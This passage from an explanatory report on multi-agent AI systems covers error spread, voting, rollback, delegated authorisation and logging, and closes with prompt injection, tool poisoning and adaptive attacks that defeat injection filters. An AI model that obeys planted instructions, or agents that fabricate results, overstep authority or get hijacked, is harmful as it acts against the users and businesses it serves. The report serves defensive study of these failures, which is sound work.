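A single agent working alone could have made many of these errors. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 42% of the original errors were wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information, 26% were fabrications, and only 8% were coordination errors. Mostly, one agent made a mistake on its own and the others failed to stop it. In one system, however, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted task in 20% of runs, so no agent worked on the user's question.

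Some failures clearly come from weak models. *MASLab* (2025) analyzes a system running on Qwen-2.5-14B, a small model. On three benchmarks, 22% to 57% of the system's errors were answers in the wrong format. A stronger model would probably avoid most of these.

But changing the design can help even with the same model. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, an agent playing the product chief sometimes ended discussions without the chief executive's consent. Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the final word, which contributed to a 9.4% increase in the success rate. According to Meiklejohn, adding a check against the task's overall goal brought a 15.6% improvement.

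Better communication alone may not be enough to prevent failures. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports that coordination failures fell only from 67.8% to 62.0% of conversations after small models were trained to share what they know. Meiklejohn also describes Silo-Bench, a set of 1,620 experiments in which agents exchanged the right information and then failed to combine it into a correct answer. A model's ability probably largely determines how many errors start, while the design of the system affects how many of them reach the result. No study here cleanly separates these two effects. Doing so would require running the same models on the same failed tasks with and without a team.

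### Do the results apply to deployed agents and newer models?

Benchmark tasks have known answers, and researchers can run them again if something goes wrong. In 92 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs, no agent changed anything in a shared or outside system. Their data therefore can't show how often an agent would erase a hotel's bookings, or whether anyone could restore them.

The failure rates in MAST are probably higher than those of many deployed systems. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used structured workflows, which give agents fewer chances to lose track of a task than the open-ended systems in MAST. But failures may be harder to detect in real chains. *MAESTRO* classifies 75% of the failures it examined as silent, meaning that the system returned a plausible but unusable answer with no error message. Researchers can find such failures by reading the trace, which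 a company usually can't do when another company's agent did the work.

These experiments also provide little evidence about chains that span more than one company, because one research group normally sets up all the agents and can read all their messages. Kim and Liu tried one pairing of models from different companies, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the orchestrator and GPT-5 in the other agents. This mixed team succeeded on 17% of the web research questions, 20 percentage points below a team that used only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drop is large, but it comes from one pairing on one benchmark.

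None of the studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The MAST traces come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Wang and colleagues analysed runs from collections published in 2025. The studies' failure rates are best treated as historical, though the types of failure may well persist.

Kim and Liu did test three newer models, but only on web research. With GPT-5.2, the best team answered 7% more questions correctly than a single agent. The gain was 39% with Gemini 3 Pro and 41% with Gemini 3 Flash. Picking the best of four layouts after seeing the results exaggerates the teams' advantage, and the gain for GPT-5.2 is only three more correct answers per hundred questions. The gain for Gemini 3 Pro, from 36% to 50% correct, is harder to dismiss, and suggests that teams can still be useful with better models.

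However, the best layout may change with the model. Independent agents did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 but slightly better with both Gemini models. Kim and Liu's formula picked the best layout for 87% of the configurations they held back for testing. For the three newer models, it picked the hybrid layout every time, but another layout always did better. A company that replaces the model in its agents would therefore need to test the layout again.

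## Which designs stop an error from spreading?

Errors are easiest to stop at the handoff, before another agent builds on them. In Singh and Pawar's finance pipeline, checks at every handoff removed far more errors than checks only at the end. Once an agent has acted on an error, someone has to undo the action, which may be impossible.

### Checking claims at the handoff

*From Spark to Fire* tests a check of this kind and defines what it has to prevent. An error spreads when another agent adopts the false claim, which means the agent's output states or implies the claim or its conclusion depends on it. Quoting the claim to reject it doesn't count. The agents reach a false consensus when the share that has adopted the claim rises above a set threshold and stays there for several rounds.

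To see how easily this happens, the researchers put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's standing instructions. They tested six common frameworks (software kits for building multi-agent systems), with three or four agents in each. In five of them, every agent adopted the notice, including the agents whose job was to review the work. In the sixth, 89% did. In LangGraph, where a supervisor directs the other agents, an error that began with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that began with a worker had an infection rate of about 10%.

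Much of this result probably comes from placing the notice in the models' standing instructions, which developers train them to follow. When the researchers instead put a plain false claim into an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final result, except when MetaGPT worked on maths problems, where it did so in 47% of runs.

The paper also adds recovery to the threshold for spreading. An error grows at first if β × ρ > δ. Here β is the chance that one message leads a reader to adopt the error, δ is the chance that an agent drops it in a given round, and ρ depends on who reads whose messages. For five agents, ρ is 4 if everyone reads everyone and 2 if four agents communicate only through a hub. The researchers estimated β at 0.67 and δ at 0 for the hub, which puts it far above the threshold. They used a meaningless codeword, which agents had little reason to reject, so real errors may fade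 faster. The rule also wrongly predicts no growth in one-way pipelines, where ρ is 0 but the codeword still reached 92% of the agents.

A design can lower β, raise δ or do both. The researchers built a program that reads every message before delivery, splits it into single claims and compares each one with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite. The rest are uncertain. In the quickest setting, the program marks them as unverified and delivers them. In the middle setting, it looks up those that come from influential agents, such as a supervisor, and in the strictest it looks up all of them. If a sender keeps repeating a contradicted claim, the program eventually removes the claim so that the chain doesn't get stuck.

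In LangGraph, the share of agents holding the error at the end fell from 80% without the program to 18% with the quickest setting and 4% with the strictest. In AutoGen, it fell from 76% to 17% and 8%. The paper's headline figure, that at least 89% of final results stayed free of the error, combines plain false claims with claims disguised as company policy or security warnings. The plain claims are a better guide to accidental errors. In MetaGPT, plain claims reached the final result in an average of 21% of runs without the program and in 0% to 4% with it. Asking each agent to review its own messages barely helped, leaving the error in 17.5% of results.

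Detecting errors does little good unless the system also blocks them. In a separate test with detection on and blocking off, only 3.1% of final results were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no protection. The system still used almost five times as many tokens, the word fragments by which companies usually charge for a model's work. But crude blocking can also prevent the agents from producing a usable result. A rival guardrail that judged whole messages kept plain false claims out of 97% of MetaGPT's results, but only 41% of runs gave a result that was both free of those claims and usable. With claim-by-claim checking, 92% to 95% of runs did.

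These checks use more tokens and time than self-review. Averaged over all the tests, a usable result without the error took about 13,000 tokens and 92 seconds with self-review, 21,000 tokens and 150 seconds with the quickest setting of the checks, and 58,000 tokens and 218 seconds with the strictest. The checks can also be wrong. The small language model that compared claims agreed with human labels about 71% of the time.

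In the hotel case, such a program might have found nothing to block, because the handoff contained no false claim and was only missing the reservation number. Ordinary software that rejects any change request without a reservation number would have caught this at almost no cost. In a study by Wang and colleagues, an AI annotator reviewed 95 failed runs after they had finished. It judged that rules about a task's scope and requirements, fixed before work starts, could have reached the error in 67% of them, and that an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have reached it in 74%. Nobody reran the tasks with these controls in place.

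A builder who can't check every handoff has to choose where to intervene. When Yu and colleagues used REPA to find a weak agent and gave it retrieved documents, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points and token use rose by 16%. The baseline had no retrieved documents, so giving them to a different agent might have produced some of the same gain.

### Voting on very small steps

Another approach is to have several agents do the same step and continue with the answer that wins a vote among them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used this method to complete more than a million steps in a row without a mistake. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With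 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

Each agent in MAKER makes a single move. It receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and it replies with the next move and the new position. The system repeats the question until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then gives the new position from that answer to the next agent. It discards answers that are very long or wrongly formatted, since these often come from confused reasoning.

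Suppose each sample is right with probability p, and all the wrong samples agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins a step with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and wins all s steps with that probability raised to the power s. The formula follows from a symmetry. For every sequence of votes that puts the wrong answer k ahead, a mirror-image sequence puts the right answer k ahead. The mirror image has k more right votes and k fewer wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. At 99% accuracy, the odds for a single sample are 99 to 1. With k = 3, they become 99³, or 970,299 to 1.

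| Lead required (k) | Chance of getting a step wrong | Chance of a million correct steps | Average samples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost 0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | almost 0% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising k from 3 to 4 costs about a third more and makes a run that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. In the actual run, k = 3 was enough because the model, GPT-4.1 mini, made errors on the order of one move in a thousand.

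The steps have to be small. If each agent made 1,000 moves before a vote, two samples would almost never match, and at 99% accuracy per move the cost would be roughly 23,000 times as high for the same k. Many tasks are harder to divide into small steps. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy themselves, so the agents only had to follow it.

The answers must also be easy to compare. Moves in a puzzle are, because they either match or don't, but two summaries of a contract can differ in every sentence and both be right. The agents must propose actions rather than perform them, because otherwise three votes to book a hotel room would produce three bookings.

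Finally, the right answer has to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. In *LEAD* (2026), o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most steps of another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, but were wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. On such steps, more votes make the right answer less likely to be chosen. If an agent is right 40% of the time, the formula gives voting a 23% chance of picking the right answer with k = 3 and a 2% chance with k = 10. Even in the Hanoi run, one step needed 18 votes because wrong answers kept recurring.

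### Do different models make different mistakes?

*LEAD* found that the hard steps often differed between models, which suggests that mixing models from different companies could help. But most of the evidence shows that models share many of their errors. N voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ (not the ρ above) are worth about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. In an example from *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), eight samples from one model with a correlation of 0.3 count as only 2.6 votes. Prompting each sample to use a different strategy did not solve the problem.

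Mixing models may not help much more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The program in *From Spark to Fire* makes essentially the same comparison at each handoff. The nine models' votes were together about as informative as 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

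Better models may share even more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote probably did worse than that model partly because weak models' votes counted as much as strong models' votes.

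Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the overlap, since they offer few ways to be wrong. But *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found shared failures on open-ended maths problems too. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, so no vote among them could have selected the right answer to those. That 5.2% is about 2.5 times what the correlations between pairs of models predicted, although 17 cases leave a wide margin of error.

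Voting therefore removes random slips well but is poor at removing misconceptions the models share. Checking the hotel's own booking records would be a more independent check than asking a second model.

### Checkpoints and rollback

Some errors will get past any check. When one does, a system can use rollback, which means returning an agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its working environment together, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt for the next try.

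Rollback works best when the original error happened by chance. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

Restoring an agent also doesn't undo its actions elsewhere, and can duplicate them. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found that none guarantees that a tool action happens exactly once. An agent restored to a point just before a bank transfer might send the money again. Ordinary payment software recognises a repeated request by an attached key, but Wang and colleagues point out that an agent writes its request anew each time, so the key may not match. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls rollback the rarest capability and finds that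 the ability to reverse outside effects is even rarer.

Some actions can be reversed by an opposite action, such as a refund for a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that reverse actions this way. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and, after a failure, carries these out in reverse order. STRATUS groups actions into short transactions, which an "undo agent" can reverse depending on a measure of severity. A model writes SagaLLM's compensating actions, so they can contain errors too. Compensation can also come too late. Restoring the hotel's bookings the next morning would not have brought back guests who had already made other plans, and there was no opposite action for the photographs.

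### Holding back irreversible actions

Delaying an action is often easier than reversing it. *Cordon* (2026) lets an agent make reversible changes in a separate copy and puts outward-facing actions, such as emails, in an outbox. It checks all the planned changes together before releasing them. The paper reports fewer failures involving irreversible effects, but modestly more delays and requests for approval. For some tasks even a short delay matters. For example, another customer might take the last room while a booking waits in the outbox.

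An outbox can stop only the actions that pass through it. The hotel's own reservation system sent the cancellation notices and deleted the folders. An outbox in Singapore would have held the request to overwrite the week's records, but a check there might not have revealed what the hotel's system would do next. The hotel could have protected itself by holding mass cancellations for an hour and keeping deleted folders for a month.

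### Automatic stops

An automatic stop ends a run when the agent crosses a fixed limit, such as one on steps, spending or changed records. It takes almost no computing power and doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Wang and colleagues judged that rules for detecting and ending stalled runs could have addressed 40% of the failures they studied. In the hotel case, a limit of one booking change per request would have stopped the specialist agent before it changed anyone else's booking.

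Such limits also interrupt legitimate large jobs and can leave a task half finished. They do not stop an individual wrong payment that is small enough to look normal. When a limit stops a job, the software must also report this to the next agent. After the content-filter stops in Wang and colleagues' sample, the software printed a final answer instead.

### Human approval

A person can notice problems that no rule anticipates, but Wang and colleagues judged that human review could have addressed only 33% of the failures they analyzed and was never the most direct remedy. The runs involved no people, so even that figure assumes an attentive reviewer.

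Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it "automation bias." Approval requests could easily encourage it. If only one in 100 of an agent's requests is wrong, the reviewer may learn to click "approve" without reading. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors when reading carefully, but reads only a quarter of the requests, catches 20% of errors overall. Reading all 100 requests would take 50 minutes at 30 seconds each. Requiring approval only for actions that are large or hard to reverse would save time and might lead reviewers to read each request more carefully.

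Even a careful reviewer can miss an error if the request doesn't show what the action will do. "Move this booking to the following week?" looks harmless, even to hotel staff who would be alarmed by "Cancel every other booking for the original week?" The hotel's reservation system had the information needed to display the second question, but it accepted the change without requiring anyone's approval.

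## How can an agent prove whom it acts for?

The hotel's reservation system also could not verify that the specialist agent was acting for the traveller. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. A hotel can authenticate an agent without knowing whether a guest asked it to make the request.

The easiest way to give an agent access to a service is to give it the user's password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from NIST, the US government's standards institute, says this has quickly become common. The agent can then do anything the user can, and the service may be unable to tell the two apart. Sharing a password also undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove afterwards who did something. If a traveller and two agents all use her password, the hotel's log attributes every action to the traveller.

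Many builders instead use an API key, a secret code that lets a program use a service. But a key doesn't prove identity, so anyone with a copy can use it. It also usually gives broad access. NIST warns that companies often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

### From the traveller's login to the hotel's check

OAuth is an authorisation standard that replaces the shared password with a token. The token is a digital permit that can be limited to certain actions and a certain time. If the hotel had used OAuth and the traveller had an account there, her request could have gone as follows.

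The booking agent sends her to the hotel's login page, where she enters her password without the agent seeing it. The hotel's authorisation server, which issues tokens, asks her whether the agent may view, change or cancel reservation 4471. She agrees, and the server gives the agent a token. The token carries a digital signature, so the reservation system can check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it.

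The booking agent then picks the specialist. If it passed on its own token, the specialist could cancel the reservation as well as move it. In a token exchange, the booking agent instead presents its token to the authorisation server and requests a narrower one for the specialist.

| | Booking agent's token | Specialist agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Acts for | The traveller | The traveller, through the booking agent |
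| Valid at | The hotel's reservation system | The hotel's reservation system |
| Allows | Viewing, changing or cancelling reservation 4471 | Changing the dates of reservation 4471 |
| Expires after | One hour | Ten minutes |

The specialist sends its token to the reservation system along with the request. The system checks the token's signature and expiry time, and whether the token is valid at this hotel. It also checks that the token was issued to the sender, which the specialist proves by signing the request with a secret key. NIST recommends one such method, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, because a thief can't use a stolen token without the key.

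Finally, the system compares the request with what the token allows. It accepts new dates for reservation 4471 and rejects an attempt to overwrite the whole week. A token this narrow would have prevented the hotel's loss if the reservation system had enforced the limit. The missing reservation number would also have been noticed earlier, because the booking agent could not have requested the second token without it.

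### What each standard contributes

No single standard covers all of these steps, but *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists several that could work together. The paper is a proposal from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems.

OAuth covers what a token permits. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth by adding an identity token with information about the user who logged in. SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity, which a companion system called SPIRE issues after checking the program. The design in Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* combines such checks with short-lived credentials and token exchange.

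A SPIFFE identity can show that a request came from a particular program, but not that the program works well or that the traveller wanted to use it. It is easiest to use within one company, which can issue and check all the identities itself. When the French and Singapore companies each issue their own, the hotel has to decide whose to trust.

Traditional OAuth permissions, called scopes, are often too coarse. A scope might be "manage bookings", with no way to specify which booking. According to NIST, this problem led to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that allows more detailed permissions, such as the one for reservation 4471.

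### Authorisation in MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth for authorisation. The client, which is the agent's side of the connection, requests tokens from an authorisation server on the user's behalf, and the protected server accepts them. The specification leaves the inner workings of the authorisation server to whoever runs it.

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires each server to check that a token was issued for that server, and forbids it from forwarding the tokens it receives to other services ("token passthrough"). Without these rules, a restaurant-booking server that received a traveller's token might be able to use it at her hotel. Clients must name the intended server when they request a token, but this ties the token to that server only if the authorisation server supports the feature.

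*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes six changes in the July version. Three of them help a client keep track of which authorisation server it is dealing with. An agent may use many MCP servers, each with a different authorisation server, and an attacker could try to make it confuse two authorisation servers and send one's secrets to the other. The client must now check the issuer's name whenever a response includes it, and it can't reuse its credentials with a different authorisation server. Under a fourth change, a client that registers itself with an authorisation server must state whether it is a web application or one installed on a device, so that the server can apply the right checks.

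The other two changes concern long tasks. An agent can request a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens without asking the user to log in again. It can also ask for more permissions partway through, and the client should keep the permissions it requested earlier. This prevents the agent from losing access it still needs, but its authority can grow as the task goes on. None of the underlying ideas are new, as Tabata stresses, and the July version applies established OAuth practice to agents.

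Companies can also use an extension called Enterprise Managed Authorization, which, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, lets them use their own login systems to control which MCP servers their staff can use. This suits an employee's agent but doesn't help a hotel that receives a request from a stranger's agent.

In A2A, the specialist can confirm that a request came from the French company's agent if that agent logs in using the method on the agent card. The login alone does not prove that a traveller asked for the change, or that the French company's agent had the right to pass on her authority.

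### When authority passes through several agents

Delegation over several handoffs should follow a simple rule, which engineers call attenuation. If A₀ is the set of actions the user may take, and A₁, A₂ and so on are the sets passed on at each handoff, then

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Aₙ

so no agent receives more authority than the one before it had. An agent may also have rights of its own. The receiving service should allow only actions that are both in Aₙ and among the rights of the agent making the request.

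The second condition is easy to get wrong. Suppose the Singapore company's account with the hotel's reservation system can change any booking, because the company serves many travellers. If the specialist uses that account, the hotel checks the company's rights instead of the traveller's. Every login is valid, but the request now carries authority over all bookings, while the traveller's authority covered only one. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, because a program with broad rights uses them for someone who has narrower ones.

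Another problem is that the hotel's log shows that the Singapore company changed the bookings, but not that it acted for the traveller. The ban on token passthrough can contribute to this. A server that may not forward the traveller's token has to obtain another one, and if that token names only the server, the next service receives no record of her. The ban is still sensible, but the new token should name both the server and the traveller.

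Infosys points out that one agent may act for several people in a single task. If the specialist handled changes for 20 travellers with one combined token, a mistake in one request could affect the other 19. Separate tokens would prevent this but require more exchanges.

WorkOS, a company that sells login software, says the problems start when one agent launches a second that calls a third, and that companies relying on deep chains should "expect to pioneer". Several drafts address parts of the problem. NIST describes Transaction Tokens as carrying information about the original authorisation along a chain of people and agents, so that authority narrows as it is passed along. Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) and the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant extend SPIFFE and OAuth. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members include technology companies and banks, told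 NIST in March that agents need finer-grained answers than today's still-maturing identity systems can give.

Even if attenuation works perfectly, the specialist can still choose the wrong week when using a token for changing the dates of reservation 4471. One reader commented under the NIST post that agents can drift from what the user originally intended even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid.

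### Recording what a buyer approved

For payments, it helps to record the terms as well as the permission. Google's AP2 and rival protocols use signed payment mandates, which record what a buyer approved. For example, a traveller could sign a statement that her agent may book one room for two nights in May for at most €300. If the agent spent €420, anyone with the mandate could see that it had exceeded the limit, and her signature would make it hard for her to deny setting that limit.

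A mandate settles only disputes about the terms it contains. If the buyer's mandate didn't mention free cancellation, it can't show whether she wanted it. A very detailed mandate avoids this problem but leaves the agent less freedom to find a good offer. A buyer who has to sign a long list of conditions may also stop reading them.

### Should agents have their own IDs?

A separate ID for each agent would help a hotel tell the agent from its user and find the company that runs the agent. In August, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported that the intelligence official Doug Cossa wanted such IDs. Cossa said US government agencies did not yet have a unified system for identifying AI agents. The identity company SpruceID told NIST that cryptographic records should make every action traceable to a responsible party.

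It is less clear what should receive the ID. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identifying information should stay fixed or change with each task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisations. A permanent ID would help an injured party find the company months later. But the company might have replaced the model or rewritten its instructions by then, so the ID alone would not show which version caused the harm. A temporary ID for each run would identify the version, but might not be traceable to the company after the run ended. Using both would solve these problems, as long as someone kept a record linking them.

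Someone also has to verify the company behind the ID. If anyone can register an agent under any name, an ID only helps a dishonest operator pose as someone else more convincingly.

Consumers' agents are the harder case because a hotel has little or no control over how a guest's agent identifies itself. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops passwordless login methods, is in the early stages of exploring credentials that tie agents to their users. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

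### What must a record of a handoff contain?

A token limits what an agent may do, but investigators also need to know what it did. Goli (2026) makes this distinction in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* and doubts that many security teams could prove what their agents did. Two industry coalitions told NIST that companies must be able to reconstruct failures and assign responsibility for them. According to Kotz's account of their comments, this requires durable logs that separate what the human intended from what the agent did.

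To reconstruct the hotel case, investigators would need at least the following:

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Who acted? | The agent's ID, the company running it, and the versions of its model and instructions |
| For whom? | The user and every agent that passed on the authority |
| With what authority? | The token's ID, limits and expiry time |
| What did the agent receive? | The exact text and files in the handoff |
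| What did it do? | Each request to a tool and the full reply, with times |
| What did it report? | The result it sent back |

The French company's log has only the fourth and sixth of these for the specialist agent. The fifth matters most, since it would show the request that overwrote the week. The record should contain the token's ID instead of the token itself, which anyone who can read the log might use.

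Booth and colleagues also ask how agents can log their actions and intent so that others can verify the log and detect any changes. One method is to add a hash to each entry, a short code calculated from the contents of the previous entry. Changing an old entry then breaks its link to the next. A company could still recalculate its entire log, so another party needs a copy of the latest hash. If both companies signed a receipt at each handoff, neither could easily change its account later. Intent is harder to record because an agent's explanation of its action is also text generated by the model and may be wrong.

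A log can also be accurate but misleading, because it can correctly record a valid token while an attacker controls the agent. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on government guidance, describes hijacked agents that approve payments or change contracts while looking legitimate in the logs.

### What OpenTelemetry adds

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for recording what software does. It groups the records of one job into a trace. Each operation, such as a search or a handoff, is a "span" linked to the one that started it, so the trace forms a tree that shows which step led to which.

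The July version of MCP specifies where a message should carry the trace's identifier, so that a trace can follow a request from the user's application through an MCP server and on to other services. It also phases out MCP's own logging feature in favour of OpenTelemetry. But the trace will have a gap if any server fails to pass on the identifier or save its spans.

In the hotel case, a shared identifier would let an investigator match the French company's handoff with the exact request in Singapore. But it wouldn't give the investigator access to the Singapore company's records, and it wouldn't prove anything, because any program that has seen the identifier can copy it into another message. Engineers developed tracing to find faults in systems whose operators cooperate, but companies in a court case may have reasons to hide their mistakes.

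### The privacy cost

A complete record of the hotel case would contain the traveller's name, her dates and anything else she told the booking agent, such as the fact that she uses a wheelchair. If every company in a chain keeps the full text, each extra agent creates another copy that someone could steal or misuse. A permanent user ID attached to every request would also let companies combine their records and follow one person across hotels, shops and clinics.

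Companies could reduce this privacy risk by storing a hash of the handoff instead of its text. If one company later produced the text, the others could check it against the hash. But a hash of very short data offers little protection. For a stay of up to two weeks starting in the next year, there are only about 5,000 possible pairs of dates, and a computer could try them all almost instantly. Adding a long random number to the data before hashing it prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

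But you can't tell what went wrong from hashes alone, so someone has to keep the original text long enough for problems to come to light. Deleting it after 30 days would protect the traveller's privacy but could destroy the evidence before a guest noticed that his photographs were gone. Some proposals would make keeping such records a legal duty.

### What is in use, and what has NIST issued?

Many companies already use OAuth and OpenID Connect for employees and ordinary software. The July 2026 version of MCP is newer, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced that support for it was being rolled out across the company's products. MCP's download figures don't measure how many servers check tokens correctly or how many chains narrow the tokens' permissions at each handoff. Probably few do, given how common shared passwords and broad keys still are.

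Much of the work on longer chains exists only as drafts, some with little standing. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), for example, is a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one expires in February 2027 unless someone renews it.

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its stated aims include leadership in international standards bodies, support for open-source agent protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The NCCoE paper appeared the same month and, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), drew more than 600 formal responses. The demonstration the NCCoE paper proposes was still described as "planned" in the programme for a talk on 10 November.

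NIST has mostly issued guidance since then. In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. In October, it followed the August blog post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The same month, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices, including collecting, retaining and analysing evidence after an incident. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers.

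The website Meta Intelligence reported that NIST would publish the first version of an AI Agent Interoperability Profile in the last quarter of 2026, using MCP and A2A as starting points. No sign of it had appeared by 6 December, and neither the NCCoE paper nor the August post mentions the profile.

The planned demonstration would not cover the hotel, because Booth and colleagues limit it at first to agents inside organisations, where the operator has more control, and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. For now, a small hotel that receives a request from an unknown agent in Singapore has to decide for itself what proof to demand.

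## How can a misled or hostile agent be contained?

A valid token shows that an agent may act for someone, but not that it is still doing what that person wants. Suppose the traveller's booking agent has a token to view, change or cancel reservation 4471. While looking for restaurants near the hotel, it opens a web page where a stranger has hidden a request to cancel the booking. If the agent treats this text as part of its job, the hotel receives a properly signed cancellation from the right agent, within the limits the traveller approved.

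### When an agent obeys what it reads

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need a password or any access to the agent. They can write the instruction into a review, an email or a document that the agent will later open.

Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into an ordinary web form and a badly written website runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate. Prompt injection may never have such a fix, as David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model receives its instructions and the web page as one sequence of text, with no built-in boundary between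 them, and predicts what comes next.

The agent is then a confused deputy, because it uses the traveller's rights on a stranger's behalf. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises builders to limit the damage a misled model can do.

In a chain, an agent that summarises the web page may also copy the hidden request into its handoff. The next agent then receives it from a known partner with a valid login, which makes it look more trustworthy than it did on the page. "Agent goal hijack" is the first of ten risks for agentic applications listed by the security organisation OWASP, and *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) includes messages between agents among the ways it can happen. The list gives security teams a shared vocabulary, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Turning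 the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security*, but it doesn't measure how well any defence works.

### Tampered tools and flawed servers

Agents also read descriptions of their tools. An MCP server sends each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it needs. In tool poisoning, someone hides instructions in that description. These instructions can affect the agent even if it never uses the tool, because the model reads the descriptions before choosing a tool.

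A harmless server can also turn hostile after people have started to trust it. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) looked for possible signs of this in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had silently changed what they advertised, for example by rewriting a description. Closer to an actual takeover, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host while keeping the same name, and MCP doesn't alert agents that already use them. Most of these moves may be innocent, such as a change of hosting company. But the registry keeps no record of tool definitions, so a user can't check there whether a tool still does what it did last month.

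Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 servers for known weaknesses. About 11% appeared to have a serious one, but only 56% of the findings that Kraishan checked by hand were real. After a correction for false alarms, the estimate falls to roughly 7.6%. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an earlier study of 1,899 servers found tool poisoning in 5.5% of them.

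Scanning code can't show how a running server behaves. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 live servers in July 2026 and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Some let an outsider reach a database or internal systems. About 92% of the servers had no OAuth login, though this is not always a flaw, since a server may offer only public information. Of the 464 servers Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6% were gone three days later, so someone investigating a mistake might find that the server behind it no longer exists.

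### Filters and training lower the odds

The most common defences either try to make the model ignore injected instructions or filter them out. They often do very well against a fixed set of known attacks, but real attackers can change their wording until an attack succeeds.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from bypassing a model's rules. Most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Automated search, reinforcement learning and human contestants raised the rate above 90% for most of them. One model, trained to ignore instructions in data, let through 2% of fixed attacks but 96% of adapted ones. Four of the defences were filters, of which three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71%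 of the time. These results are close to the worst case, since the attackers had ample computing power and could see the filters' confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

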